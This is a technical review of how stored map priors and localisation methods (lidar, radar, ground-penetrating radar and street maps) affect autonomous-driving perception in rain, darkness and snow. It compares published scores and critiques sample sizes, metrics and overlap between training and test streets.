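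*HDMapNet* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reported early weather scores for a network that drew its own street map without a map prior. The scores are intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by prediction and truth divided by the total area they cover. This is a severe test for thin lines. If the predicted and true lines are both three cells wide and the prediction is one cell too far to the side, they share two of the four cells they cover, for an IoU of 50 out of 100.

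With cameras and lidar together, HDMapNet scored 44.9 in normal conditions, 39.3 at night and 38.7 in rain, so darkness and rain each lowered its score by about an eighth. Over all conditions, the cameras did better on lane dividers (40.6, against 26.7 for lidar) and lidar did better on road boundaries (44.6, against 39.5). Li and colleagues suggest that paint stands out by its colour, while a road's edge often has a change in height that lidar can measure. Later studies tried to use a map to recover the performance lost in darkness and rain.

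### Three kinds of stored map

*SatMap* (Mazumder and Flohr, 2026) added a satellite photograph to the camera-only system MapTR and merged the two by convolution. SatMap is a different system from SATMapTR. The photograph doesn't come from the car's sensors, so rain on the lens can't affect it.

*Neural Map Prior for Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that stores a neural network's intermediate features from earlier drives. When a car reaches a place, the system retrieves the features stored for that place and combines them with the current ones by cross-attention. A learned gate then sets how much of the stored version to overwrite. A car can use features from another car's drive through the same place on a dry day.

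HRMapNet, the system Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe in *Enhancing Vectorized Map Perception with Historical Rasterized Maps* (2024), stores only its finished predictions. Its map is a grid of 30-centimetre cells, each with a running total for every type of map element, and takes up only about a megabyte per kilometre of road. Detecting a divider in a cell adds 30 to that cell's divider total, and detecting none subtracts 1. This resembles adding log-odds, except that the amounts are the same in all conditions. A line detected at night through a wet lens therefore counts as much as one detected at noon, and it takes 30 misses to cancel either detection.

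The table shows each system's score without and with its prior. The Neural Map Prior figures are IoU averaged over dividers, crossings and boundaries, and the others are mAP.

| System | Clear or normal | Rain | Night | Rain at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatMap | sun 62.1 → 76.1, cloud 60.5 → 80.2 | 52.8 → 56.2 | – | – |
| Neural Map Prior | 43.6 → 48.8 | 40.6 → 46.5 | 40.4 → 48.1 | 34.5 → 37.4 |
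| HRMapNet, map empty at first | 64.6 → 69.4 | 50.8 → 62.6 | 39.6 → 42.6 | – |
| HRMapNet, map from training drives | 64.6 → 85.9 | 50.8 → 72.9 | 39.6 → 74.8 | – |

Bayes' rule implies that a map should add most where the cameras are weakest. SatMap showed the opposite pattern, gaining 14.0 points in sun and 19.7 under cloud but only 3.4 in rain. Neural Map Prior gained 5.2 points in normal conditions, 5.9 in rain and 7.7 at night, as the rule suggests, but only 2.9 in rain at night. Starting from an empty map, HRMapNet gained 4.8 points in normal conditions, 11.8 in rain and 3.0 at night. Its gain grew steadily as the cameras got worse only when it started with a map from the training drives, rising from 21.3 to 22.1 to 35.2 points.

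### Small samples and different streets

If a tenth of the validation drives took place at night, the night scores rest on 15 drives, or five minutes of driving. None of the three studies gives an error margin for these scores. Pedestrian crossings make the problem worse, because they are rare but count for a third of the average. The gains from Neural Map Prior look different when split by type of element:

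| Conditions | Dividers | Crossings | Boundaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | +4.19 | +5.78 | +5.64 | +5.20 |
| Rain | +4.39 | +3.72 | +9.65 | +5.92 |
| Night | +3.64 | +12.61 | +6.93 | +7.73 |
| Rain at night | +5.46 | 0.00 | +3.24 | +2.90 |

Most of the extra gain at night comes from crossings. Without them, the average gain is nearly the same in normal conditions (4.9 points) and at night (5.3). Crossings also lower the gain for rain at night, from 4.4 points to 2.9. The network scored zero on them there with and without the prior, so either those drives contained almost no crossings or neither version could detect them. Xiong and colleagues attribute the weak result to the small sample and to the lack of earlier drives on those streets, and the crossing scores support the first part of that explanation. The gain in rain comes mainly from road boundaries and rises to 7.0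 when crossings are left out.

The streets also differed between conditions. Without any prior, the network scored 49.3 on dividers in normal conditions and 55.8 in rain at night. Rain and darkness can't have made the paint easier to see, so the streets on those drives must have had dividers easier to find. Differences in gains across weather are therefore partly due to the streets.

SatMap's results show how large this effect may be. Its baseline, MapTR, did about equally well in sun and under cloud, yet adding the photograph helped by 5.7 points more under cloud than in sun. Glare and hard shadows should have made the photograph more useful in sun, so the difference probably comes from the streets or from how well the photograph showed them. SatMap's gains in sun and rain differ by 10.6 points, which is less than twice as much, so part of that gap could easily have the same cause.

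### Networks that can't do without their cameras

Mazumder and Flohr explain the small gain in rain differently. They say their network learned to use the photograph as context that improves the camera features, so it can't make up for features that the rain has already spoiled. SatMap doesn't measure how good the camera image is.

A test with a different prior shows that such dependence can be severe. In *PreSight*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2024) used photographs from earlier drives to train a neural radiance field, a network that learns the three-dimensional structure of a scene from pictures. They then stored visual features for the surfaces it had found and added them to StreamMapNet, a camera-based mapping network. On streets that hadn't appeared in training, the prior raised StreamMapNet's mAP from 11.1 to 25.7. When the team replaced the camera features with zeros, the score fell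 to 1.9, but a version trained on the prior alone scored 19.8. The stored features alone were therefore enough to produce better maps than the cameras alone, but the network trained on both couldn't use the stored information without the camera features.

This makes Mazumder and Flohr's explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. Rain doesn't replace camera features with zeros, and MapTR still scored 52.8 in rain. SATMapTR also merges its inputs without checking the camera's condition, yet it gained far more in simulated darkness than on clean images. If dependence on the cameras were the full explanation, SATMapTR should have had the same problem.

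Geographic overlap may provide the missing part. All three studies took their weather scores from the official nuScenes split, in which most validation frames lie close to a training frame. HRMapNet's results suggest that the rainy drives are an exception. Its baseline, which uses no map, scored 11 points higher in rain than at night, but with the map from the training drives, HRMapNet scored slightly lower in rain (72.9) than at night (74.8). A nearly perfect map should have kept the score higher in rain, so the training drives may have covered those streets less well, leaving gaps in the map.

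If SatMap's rainy drives were the same ones, its network also had less chance to memorise those streets together with their photographs. The 3.4-point gain might then be closer to what the photograph adds in an unfamiliar place, and the gains in sun and cloud might be inflated. Anyone with the dataset could check this by counting how many rainy validation frames lie near a training frame. Mazumder and Flohr don't report that count or a separate score for night.

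### Maps from the same drive, from earlier drives and from the training data

A map that starts empty adds little the first time a car drives down a street. Zhang and colleagues point out that many frames in their test benefit only from the frames just before them. On a dark street, the map then contains only what the cameras could detect a few seconds earlier in the same darkness, which probably explains why the gain at night was only 3.0. Even a few seconds of memory can help in rain, because a droplet or reflection may hide a marking in one frame and not in the next, but a faint line on an unlit road stays faint from frame to frame.

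Xiong and colleagues measured the two sources of memory separately, using a simpler version of their system. Stored features from the same drive raised the average IoU from 43.0 to 45.3, and features from several drives raised it to 46.8. More than half of the gain required no earlier visit. The comparison combines results from all weather, so it doesn't show how much a dry-weather visit helps on a wet day, even though that benefit is the main argument for storing the features.

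Earlier visits seem to help HRMapNet. Its map of the validation streets was poor, with an IoU of only 35.6 against the true map. Even so, when Zhang and colleagues ran the same drives a second time with this map already loaded, mAP over all conditions rose from 67.2 to 72.6. The second run used the same images, but each frame could draw on predictions from all the drives, including later ones.

The map from the training drives raised the score much further, to 83.7. But the network had been trained on the correct answers for those drives, so its predictions on them were close to a copy of the true map. Where validation streets overlapped with training streets, HRMapNet could get most of the answer from the map. Its score of 74.8 at night is the best evidence from real darkness that an accurate map can make up for poor visibility. It provides little evidence about how well an ordinary map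 would work if it were made on streets where nobody had labelled the answers.

*D2HDMap* (Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nissan, shows how different those two situations are. On nuScenes streets kept out of training, a network scored 80.7 with the true dividers, crossings and boundaries as its prior, and 38.4 without a prior. When the prior gave only the centre line of each lane, the score was 44.8, and removing the prior lowered it by 7.0 points. The centre lines came from the dataset's own accurate map and contained little information about crossings. The study shows one rainy scene and one night scene in which these lines helped, but gives no scores by weather.

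Other priors also gained less on unfamiliar streets. HRMapNet beat StreamMapNet there by 3.2 points, 37.1 to 33.9. Neural Map Prior's gains differed widely between two tests. Xiong and colleagues tested it only in Boston, on streets not used for training and with at least one earlier drive for every test frame. It raised the average IoU from 22.2 to 29.1. Yuan and colleagues trained it on one district of Boston and one of Singapore, then tested it in two other districts of Singapore. There it added only 0.7 points, from 25.8 to 26.5, while their own prior, PreSight, reached 34.4. Features trained for one network may not transfer well to a new district. PreSight's features come from a general-purpose image network, which perhaps makes them less dependent on the training streets. Yuan and colleagues also show their system reconstructing a junction barely visible in low light, but this too is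 a single example.

### Complete lines and correct lines

*Localization-Guided Foreground Augmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Yong, Qu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Toyota, describes LG-FA, a module meant to fill the gaps that rain and darkness leave in the map predicted by an existing network. LG-FA first merges the lines from individual frames into one larger map. It then aligns the current frame with that map and looks for stretches of line that the frame lacks. It connects the line directly across short gaps and copies the missing piece from the larger map for longer ones.

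Yong and colleagues define the "completion rate" as the elements detected as a share of the maximum achievable coverage. Across all 150 validation drives, it rose from 30.5% to 99.5% for pedestrian crossings, from 20.1% to 100% for lane dividers and from 38.9% to 100% for road boundaries. The method almost guarantees a score near 100%, because the module uses its own map to fill in whatever is missing.

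The completion rate doesn't measure whether the lines are in the right place or exist at all. Suppose a guardrail's shadow looks like a lane divider for three seconds, and the network adds it to the map. When the car moves on and the camera correctly detects no divider there, the module treats the absence as a gap and fills it, which raises the completion rate but makes the map less accurate. LG-FA discards very short fragments that appear in only one frame, but a shadow can last much longer.

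Yong and colleagues also compared the predictions with the official nuScenes map, which gives a better idea of accuracy. For each drive, they calculated the average distance between predicted and true lines, measured in both directions. The median was 0.49 metres for dividers and 0.53 metres for boundaries, but in a tenth of the drives the error was more than about 1.2 metres. Crossings had a similar median of 0.55 metres but a much higher mean of 2.16 metres. These figures leave out any drive where either the prediction or the true map lacked that type of element, so predicting a crossing on a drive that has none doesn't raise the error.

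Rain and night appear only as examples, in two rainy scenes and one dark one. An introductory picture also includes snow, without scores. Because the map comes from the network's own predictions, an entirely dark drive would give LG-FA a map made in the dark. The module could still usefully join fragments from different frames, but it couldn't add a divider that the cameras never detected.

### How a map of fixed things helps to find moving ones

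A map of the road can help the software interpret a handful of lidar points, even though it contains no pedestrians or traffic. *HDNET* (Yang, Liang and Urtasun, 2020) used the ground height and a road mask from an HD map to detect vehicles. On a road that rises by one degree, the surface 70 metres ahead is 1.22 metres higher than it would be on the flat, so a low object there can appear as high as the roof of a car nearby. The software subtracted the mapped ground height from the height of each lidar point, which left the point's height above the road. The network received the road mask as an extra layer of its BEV grid.

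Together they raised average precision by 2.4 points from a baseline of 81.8. The gain grew with distance, from nothing within 10 metres to 3.4 points between 30 and 50 metres and 5.5 between 50 and 70 metres, where lidar returns are sparse. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, though here distance rather than weather weakens the data. The scores don't separate rain or darkness from other conditions.

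When Yang and colleagues deleted every detection outside the road mask, precision fell by 1.1 points, because the detector couldn't recover from errors in the mask. When the mask was an input instead, the network could use lidar data to overrule it. But the network could still come to rely on the mask too much. A version that always had the mask in training lost 11.6 points when it was missing. Randomly withholding the mask during training cut that loss to 0.2 points without reducing the gain when the mask was available.

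Stored ground height could help on a wet road, where false lidar points below the surface can distort the car's own estimate of the ground. Snow may cause problems, though, because HDNET sorted lidar points into layers 20 centimetres high, and snow that deep would raise the entire road surface by one layer. The network's input would then resemble a low object covering the whole street, which was probably absent from its training data.

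*Hindsight is 20/20* (You, Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses stored lidar scans from up to five earlier drives to help detect cars and pedestrians. A distant bush may return only a few points, much like a car or a pedestrian, but a car that passed close to it on an earlier drive recorded it in detail. If nothing stood there on any of the earlier drives, the points more likely belong to something that moves. A network turns the old scans into features for blocks 30 centimetres wide, and each new lidar point receives the features stored around its position. The detector learns from labelled examples how to use these features.

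You et al. tested this with four detectors on a dataset from Lyft, with separate streets for training and testing. The gains in average precision within 80 metres were modest for cars and very large for pedestrians.

| Detector | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 64.4 → 68.9 | 17.2 → 43.6 | 29.5 → 46.6 |
| SECOND | 62.9 → 68.7 | 22.1 → 42.1 | 38.9 → 49.1 |
| PointRCNN | 65.1 → 70.7 | 22.1 → 43.7 | 44.8 → 53.0 |
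| PV-RCNN | 65.8 → 73.5 | 14.9 → 35.5 | 37.0 → 48.1 |

SECOND's score for cyclists within 30 metres was the only one to fall, by 5.8 points. At that distance, the live scan is usually good enough on its own.

These results qualify the rule that a map can't make up for an unseen pedestrian. Knowing that a spot is normally empty can let a detector find her from as few as five lidar points, but the old scans don't help if lidar returns none. Snow would also weaken the reasoning behind the method, because a fresh snowbank produces thousands of points where earlier drives found empty space. A detector trained on dry streets might mistake parts of it for parked cars. The Lyft scores from You and colleagues are broken down by distance and object type but not by weather, so they can't show how often this would happen.

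Old scans can even make movable objects harder to find. Yuan and colleagues gave past lidar data to a camera-based network that labels small cubes of space around the car. Its score for fixed things such as road surface and buildings rose from 38.2 to 53.9, but its score for movable objects fell from 24.4 to 21.7. They attribute the drop to vehicles left in the old scans, which the network couldn't tell from permanent structures. With their own prior, from which they had removed vehicles and people, the score for movable objects stayed at 24.4.

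Even when a prior built from past drives does no harm, it improves camera-based detection only a little. In *Leveraging Vision-Based Point Cloud Map Priors for Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026), a map of three-dimensional points reconstructed from earlier camera images raised a combined detection score by only 1.2 points out of 100, or almost 2 where earlier drives covered the street well. The same kind of prior improved map construction by 8.7 mAP, from 66.9 to 75.6. Adding only the positions of the mapped points brought 1.4 mAP of that gain, and the rest came with visual features that describe what each point looks like.

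### What exists for real snow

None of these studies reports a score for perception with a map prior in real snow, although the recordings for such a test exist. In *Ithaca365* (2022), a car drove the same 15-kilometre route 40 times, through city, countryside and a university campus, in sun, rain, snow and darkness. Researchers can therefore compare weather conditions on the same streets, which nuScenes doesn't allow. The labels include the full extent of the road, including parts hidden by vehicles. The performance of ordinary detectors without a prior varied widely between weather conditions.

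Later projects have mostly used Ithaca365 for other purposes. *Memorize What Matters* (2024), which separates permanent scenery from passing objects, selected ten drives with similar weather: seven cloudy, two sunny and one rainy. *Unsupervised Adaptation from Repeated Traversals for Autonomous Driving* (2023) used earlier drives to adapt lidar detectors from Germany to the Ithaca route, and grouped its results by object type and distance. *Semantic and Feature Guided Uncertainty Quantification of Visual Localization for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) used the snowy and dark drives, but to estimate the car's position. Boreas and CADC, two Canadian datasets, also contain snow, and Boreas repeats one route through the seasons.

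A direct test would build the prior from Ithaca365's snow-free drives, then compare how well a network marks the road on the snowy drives with and without the prior. Both versions of the network should be trained on some snowy images, and neither should be trained on the test streets. Without such a test, the closest result is SATMapTR's score in simulated snow.

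## Finding the car's position on the map when sensors are degraded

Even an accurate map gives perception wrong information if the car misjudges its own position or heading. A car usually estimates both by matching camera or lidar data to a stored record of the surroundings. Snow or darkness can therefore hide the road and also cause the car to misalign the map that should make up for the lost view.

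Satellite positioning works in the dark and in snow, but it is too coarse by itself. Ort, Gilitschenski and Rus (2020), in *Autonomous Navigation in Inclement Weather based on a Localizing Ground Penetrating Radar*, put the usual error at more than a metre, even after combining GPS with inertial and wheel sensors. A 1.7-metre-wide car in a 3.6-metre American lane has slightly less than a metre to spare on each side. Corrections from a fixed base station reduce the error to about 2 centimetres, but the station used in that paper had a range of only 9 kilometres. Tall buildings also make positioning less accurate. Lisus, Papais and colleagues (2026), in *Boreas Road Trip*, used survey-grade equipment in Toronto and refined the positions after each drive, but on a downtown route the results for the same spot differed by up to 80 centimetres between drives.

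Heading errors add to position errors. If the estimated position is off by *b* metres sideways and the heading by δ radians, a map point *x* metres ahead moves sideways by about

$$b + x\,\delta$$

when both errors act in the same direction. One degree is 0.0175 radians, so it moves a point 50 metres ahead by 0.87 metres. An error of 0.02 radians moves it by a full metre, more than a quarter of a lane's width.

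A position error along the road is less harmful on a straight street, because shifting a straight lane line along its length doesn't move it sideways. But the error still misplaces pedestrian crossings, and in bends it also misplaces the road's edges. Where the road has turned by 30 degrees, a forward error of 2 metres puts the edge 1 metre out of place.

### Matching lidar and radar scans to a stored drive

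Burnett, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are We Ready for Radar to Replace Lidar in All-Weather Mapping*, describe a typical form of scan matching. A first drive records the street as a chain of short three-dimensional maps. On a later drive, the software makes a first guess from the last known position and the car's motion since then, which is called odometry. It pairs every live lidar point with the nearest map point, adjusts the guess to bring the pairs closer together, and repeats both steps until the position settles. In simplified form, it minimises

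$$E(T)=\sum_j \big(n_j\cdot(p_j-Tq_j)\big)^2$$

where *q* is a live point, *T* the position and heading that place it on the map, *p* the nearest map point and *n* the direction perpendicular to the surface there. Another term keeps the answer close to the first guess.

This sum counts only the distance perpendicular to each surface. House fronts along the street therefore fix the car's sideways position, and the ground fixes its height and tilt. To fix the car's position along the road, the lidar needs surfaces that face up or down the street, such as the end wall of a house.

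Falling snow adds lidar points that have no counterpart in the map, and settled snow changes the shape of the ground. Snow and water also change the brightness of lidar echoes, which causes problems for methods that match it. To make matching more robust, Ryan Wolcott and Ryan Eustice used Gaussian mixture maps, which store a spread of likely values for each patch of ground instead of a single value. Burnett and colleagues cite this method as reasonably robust to weather. The weather survey by Zhang and colleagues also lists a 2017 method by Aldibaja and colleagues that matches echo brightness on roads wet with snow.

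Burnett and colleagues expected radar to do better than lidar in a snowstorm. They tested both on Boreas, a dataset from a car that drove the same 8-kilometre suburban route in Toronto repeatedly for a year. They made the map from one drive in November 2020 and localised six later drives on it, 48 kilometres in all. The table gives the root-mean-square errors in sideways position and heading.

| Drive | Lidar on lidar map | Radar on radar map | Radar on lidar map |
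|---|---|---|---|
| Snowstorm, January | 2.3 cm, 0.04° | 4.8 cm, 0.23° | 9.5 cm, 0.18° |
| Rain, June | 2.5 cm, 0.05° | 6.9 cm, 0.25° | 6.9 cm, 0.14° |
| Night, September | 3.0 cm, 0.05° | 6.7 cm, 0.27° | 6.3 cm, 0.16° |
| Mean of six drives | 3.2 cm, 0.04° | 6.0 cm, 0.24° | 7.0 cm, 0.15° |

Lidar also did better in the snowstorm, even though ice on the sensor blocked about a quarter of its view. Its largest sideways error, 6.0 centimetres, occurred on a drive eight days after the mapping drive. The reference positions were accurate only to within 2 to 4 centimetres, so most of the differences in lidar error between drives aren't meaningful.

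The snowflakes had little effect because the software discards most of them before matching. For each point, it checks whether the neighbouring points form a flat patch, as they do on a wall or a road, and drops the point if they don't. A flake in mid-air rarely belongs to a flat patch. During matching, the software also ignores pairs of points that remain far apart.

This is good evidence that ordinary snowfall doesn't stop lidar localisation on a street lined with houses. It's weaker evidence about lidar in general, since the same Toronto group supplied the recordings and the software. The group's own program was the only entry in the localisation contest on Boreas until *2Fast-2Lamaa* (2024), a newer lidar system, entered. The drives also didn't include the conditions in which radar should outperform lidar according to physical models, such as rain above 25 millimetres an hour or dense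 fog. The results are therefore compatible with the earlier finding that lidar localisation may fail in extreme storms.

Radar remains useful as a backup. Its maps take up 5.6 megabytes per kilometre, against 86.4 for lidar, but lack the detail a company would need to draw lanes and crossings. Matching live radar to an existing lidar map avoids a second survey but reduces accuracy by a few centimetres. Production cars have cheaper radars than the rotating one on the Boreas car. *All-Weather sub-50-cm Radar-Inertial Positioning* (2020) proposes a method for these cheaper radars, using a radar map that ordinary users' cars could build as they drive.

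If matching fails, the car must rely on odometry alone, and its estimated position drifts. In the January snowstorm, lidar odometry drifted by 0.5% of the distance travelled and radar odometry by 2.3%, or roughly 0.5 and 2.3 metres over 100 metres. With radar odometry alone, the estimated position would leave the car's lane on the map within a block. Snow is apparently not the cause of radar's drift, since *Radar Odometry Combining Probabilistic Estimation and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2021) measured 2.0% in snow and 2.1% in sun.

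### Snowbanks and bare walls

Snow on the ground was worse than falling snow. Lisus and colleagues ran the same lidar software on newer recordings and got poorer results on a suburban route than the 2022 paper had reported. They traced the poorer results to drives after a heavy snowstorm, when snowbanks lined the road. They then tested every combination of clear and snowy maps and drives.

| Map | Drive | Sideways error | Forward error | Height error | Roll error |
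|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 1.4 cm | 3.3 cm | 3.0 cm | 0.02° |
| Clear | Snowbanks | 2.5 cm | 4.0 cm | 18.9 cm | 0.15° |
| Snowbanks | Clear | 2.2 cm | 4.4 cm | 17.1 cm | 0.21° |
| Snowbanks | Snowbanks | 2.1 cm | 4.3 cm | 5.6 cm | 0.05° |

The pattern follows from the matching formula, in which the ground determines the car's height and tilt, and house fronts determine its sideways position. Snowbanks raise the ground but don't change the house fronts. A winter map removes most of the error on winter drives but causes the same error after the thaw, so a company would need both a winter map and a snow-free one.

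A sideways error of 2.5 centimetres is negligible for lane lines on a BEV grid. The height error of 19 centimetres matters to systems that use the map in three dimensions. HDNET divides height into 20-centimetre layers, so this error would shift the scene by almost a whole layer. The height error also matters when software draws the map onto a camera image. With a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a crossing 40 metres away would appear at about 36 or 46 metres, depending on whether the error is up or down.

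The shape of the roadside affected localisation far more than the snow did. Lisus and colleagues counted a drive as a success if its forward and sideways errors stayed below 3 metres. On the suburban and industrial routes, which had snowbanks and a snowstorm, lidar and radar succeeded on all 13 drives. Over all nine kinds of road except downtown, lidar failed on 14 of 42 drives and radar on 11. Lidar failed on every drive through a tunnel or on an elevated highway. Radar succeeded on six of the eight tunnel drives, with an average error of 10 centimetres sideways but 89 centimetres forward.

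Lidar can't determine the car's forward position between smooth parallel walls, because a scan matches the map equally well anywhere along them. The programs used settings chosen for suburban streets, so better tuning might prevent some of these failures. A newer type of lidar could also help, because it measures the speed of each point it hits and so needs no landmarks to determine how far the car has moved. In the tunnel, its odometry drifted by 0.34% on successful drives, compared with 2.03% for the ordinary lidar. Lower drift gives the car more time to find its position on the map, which odometry alone doesn't provide.

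### Landmarks under the road

Ort and colleagues used features under the road instead of on its surface. They mounted a flat radar array, 1.5 metres wide, behind a Toyota Prius, 32 centimetres above the road. The array sends radio waves of 100 to 400 megahertz 2 to 3 metres into the ground, and rocks, roots and boundaries between soil layers reflect them. Each sweep produces a vertical image of the ground, with 11 columns across the width of the array and 369 depth steps.

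The system stores these pictures with rough GPS positions during a mapping drive. On later drives, it compares the current picture with those stored near the car's GPS position. It tries many combinations of position, heading and tilt, and picks the one that best matches the current echoes to the stored ones. It then combines this estimate with data from wheel and inertial sensors.

The team tested the system over six months on unmarked roads at a closed rural site in Massachusetts and measured its mean errors over 17 kilometres.

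| Condition | Total error | Sideways error |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.34 m | 0.26 m |
| Snow | 0.39 m | 0.29 m |
| Rain | 0.77 m | 0.40 m |
| Human driver, all weather | 0.27 m | 0.20 m |
| Autonomous driving, all weather | 0.50 m | 0.36 m |

Snow made almost no difference to the total error, while rain more than doubled it. Rainwater soaks into the soil and changes how the soil reflects radio waves. The comparison is slightly uncertain because the driving mode also affected the errors, and the results for each type of weather combine both modes. The car drove itself for more than 8 kilometres without an unplanned takeover, but at no more than 10 to 20 miles an hour.

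VentureBeat reported an error of about an inch in snow and 5.5 inches in rain, but those figures match the increase in error over clear weather. The total sideways error in rain was 40 centimetres, or nearly 16 inches. An average error of that size would still leave more than half a metre of a normal lane on that side, though the error at individual moments can be much larger.

These errors are about ten times as large as lidar's errors in the Toronto snowstorm, but lidar had houses there to match against the map. Buried structure should be most useful for locating the car on open roads, which have few landmarks above ground.

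The map covers only a narrow strip of ground, which is a serious limitation. If the car moves a metre to the side to avoid a snowbank, only about a third of the array passes over mapped ground. This is also why errors grew when the car steered itself, since it followed the mapped path less exactly than a human did. MIT News noted that researchers still had to join maps from several lanes and make the hardware smaller.

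Ort, Gilitschenski and Rus (2023) released 450 kilometres of recordings in *GROUNDED* for work on two open problems, changing lanes and using a map made in different weather. Their score for the weather task treats errors of 10 centimetres sideways, 1 metre forward and 0.57 degrees of heading as equally bad. That may suit a car following a path, but it's lenient on heading for a car that projects the map far ahead, because a 0.57-degree error moves a lane line 50 metres away by half a metre.

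A more recent system, *GPR-OdomNet* (2025), uses a neural network to estimate distance travelled by comparing successive underground images, which could reduce drift between map matches. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Localizing Ground-Penetrating Radar* recommends combining several independent localisation methods, since any sensor can fail. Underground radar suits this role well because the conditions that disturb it are mostly different from those that disturb a camera.

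### Using the street map itself to correct the position

All the methods so far need a special map of landmarks. *Robust Vehicle Localization and Tracking in Rain using Street Maps* (Tan and Meghjani, 2024) uses the roads in OpenStreetMap instead. Its program, Map-Fusion, starts from GPS and then tracks the car by visual odometry, which estimates motion from successive camera images. Raindrops on the lens make this estimate drift.

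For every new estimate, Map-Fusion finds the best matching point on a road, counting each degree of difference in direction as heavily as a metre of distance. If the car appears to be further from the road than the road's width, assumed to be 3 metres per lane, the program uses a probabilistic constraint to pull the estimate back towards the road, so the odometry and any GPS readings still have some influence. The table shows the average position errors with DROID-SLAM, a neural network for visual odometry.

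| Dataset | Conditions | Without street map | With street map |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Clear, mean of nine routes | 2.7 m | 2.1 m |
| Oxford RobotCar | Clear | 10.2 m | 3.4 m |
| Oxford RobotCar | Rain, first drive | 10.4 m | 4.0 m |
| Oxford RobotCar | Rain, second drive | 18.2 m | 10.1 m |
| Oxford RobotCar | Rain at night | lost | lost |
| 4Seasons, GPS every 5 seconds | Clear | 0.50 m | 0.49 m |
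| 4Seasons, GPS every 5 seconds | Rain | 0.56 m | 0.57 m |
| Singapore, GPS every 5 seconds | Heavy rain, mean of three drives | 4.1 m | 3.6 m |

"Lost" means an error of more than 20 metres. The street map helped most in Oxford, where it reduced the error by 6.8 metres on the clear drive and by 6.3 and 8.1 metres on the rainy ones. The benefit was similar in both conditions because the map corrected drift whatever the cause. It did not help when GPS was frequent and the error was already near half a metre. On some KITTI routes where odometry was already accurate, a poor match to the map made the position estimate worse, in one case by 0.85 metres.

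In a tunnel, where GPS is unavailable, DROID-SLAM lost track of the car's position with and without the map. ORB-SLAM3, which combines cameras with inertial sensors, did better, and the map cut its error from 5.5 to 3.8 metres in clear weather. When rain wet the lenses before the car entered the tunnel, at least one of ORB-SLAM3's three runs failed.

Tan and Meghjani acknowledge that Map-Fusion can't correct drift along the direction of travel. A centre line looks the same at every point of a straight road, so an estimate 10 metres too far forward still lies on the road. Map-Fusion can detect the error at a turn, but not in a tunnel or on a long straight road. Before measuring accuracy, they also shifted and rotated each complete estimated track to fit the true one. A car on the road can't do this, so its errors would probably be larger than those reported.

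A fleet operator can use Map-Fusion to find which street a vehicle is on, one of its intended uses, but it isn't accurate enough to place lane lines. Using the same street map for both position and perception also risks letting one map error affect both. If a road's centre line is several metres off on the map, Map-Fusion may pull the car's estimated position towards it, and the prior would then show a road at that wrong position.

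### How much misplacement the networks tolerate

Two of the satellite systems tested under simulated camera failure were also tested with misplaced photographs. Huang and colleagues tested SATMapTR by adding random noise to the car's position and heading. The columns give the typical size (standard deviation) of the position noise, the rows give that of the heading noise, and the cells give the mAP on clean camera images.

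| Heading noise | 0 m | 0.05 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 rad | 73.75 | 73.16 | 73.02 | 72.02 |
| 0.005 rad | 72.96 | 72.92 | 72.83 | 71.88 |
| 0.01 rad | 72.68 | 72.53 | 72.38 | 71.43 |
| 0.02 rad | 70.66 | 70.64 | 70.51 | 69.61 |

The largest position and heading errors together lowered SATMapTR's score by 4.1 points, with heading errors causing more of the loss. It still scored well above the camera-only MapTRv2. Huang and colleagues cite 0.1 metres and 0.01 radians as typical requirements for self-driving cars, and errors of that size lowered the score by only 1.4 points. They credit the convolutions that process the photograph, which can compensate for small shifts. However, the tests used the split in which training and test streets overlap, so the network may have relied partly on memorised streets.

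Kim and colleagues tested ReSMap on separate streets with much larger errors. They misaligned one satellite image in five with a random shift of typically 1 metre, a rotation of typically 5 degrees, or both. The single-frame version's score fell 8.2%, from 47.3 to 43.4 mAP. The version with memory lost 5.5%, perhaps because the memory strengthens the camera features.

Those percentages look mild because only one image in five was misplaced. If those images caused the whole 3.9-point loss, the score on the affected frames would be about 20 points lower, at roughly 28. This is a rough estimate, because mAP isn't a simple average over frames, but it suggests that ReSMap could lose around 40% of its score if every image were misplaced this badly.

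In another test, Kim and colleagues replaced one photograph in five with the one for the previous or next frame, as if the position had arrived late. The loss was slightly larger, at 8.9% without memory and 6.0% with it. The dataset has about two labelled frames a second, so at 36 kilometres an hour the photograph would be 5 metres too far forward or back along the road. That would displace crossings far more than the lane lines of a straight street.

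The table compares these artificial errors with those Burnett and colleagues measured in the snowstorm. The last column combines position and heading errors, assuming they are independent.

| Source of error | Sideways | Heading | Typical sideways shift 50 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, snowstorm | 0.02 m | 0.04° | 0.04 m |
| Radar, snowstorm | 0.05 m | 0.23° | 0.20 m |
| Radar on lidar map, snowstorm | 0.10 m | 0.18° | 0.19 m |
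| SATMapTR test, largest noise | 0.20 m | 1.15° | 1.0 m |
| ReSMap test, shift and rotation | 1.0 m | 5° | 4.5 m |

On a street with houses, lidar and radar localisation errors in snow are several times smaller than the largest errors that SATMapTR tolerated. The test setting closest to radar in the snowstorm, with noise of 0.05 metres and 0.005 radians, lowered SATMapTR's score by less than a point. Underground radar in rain has a sideways error of 0.40 metres, which is outside the range SATMapTR tested. Map-Fusion's errors of several metres in rain are beyond the range of both tests, as is the position error of a car whose lidar can no longer be matched to the map in a tunnel.

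The measured errors are also relative to an earlier drive by the same car. A satellite photograph may be misaligned with that drive, which would add to the total error. For nuScenes, Kim and colleagues had photographs that another team had already aligned with the recordings. Their Google Maps images for Argoverse 2 had not been aligned this way, yet ReSMap with memory still beat MapTracker on that dataset.

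Real errors also last longer than the noise in these tests. Huang and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, drew random errors for individual frames, so the next frame could be almost right. A snowbank or a badly aligned photograph causes the same error for a whole street, so a network can't average it out by combining frames. Burnett and colleagues found a steady bias of this kind in forward position and heading when they matched radar to lidar maps.

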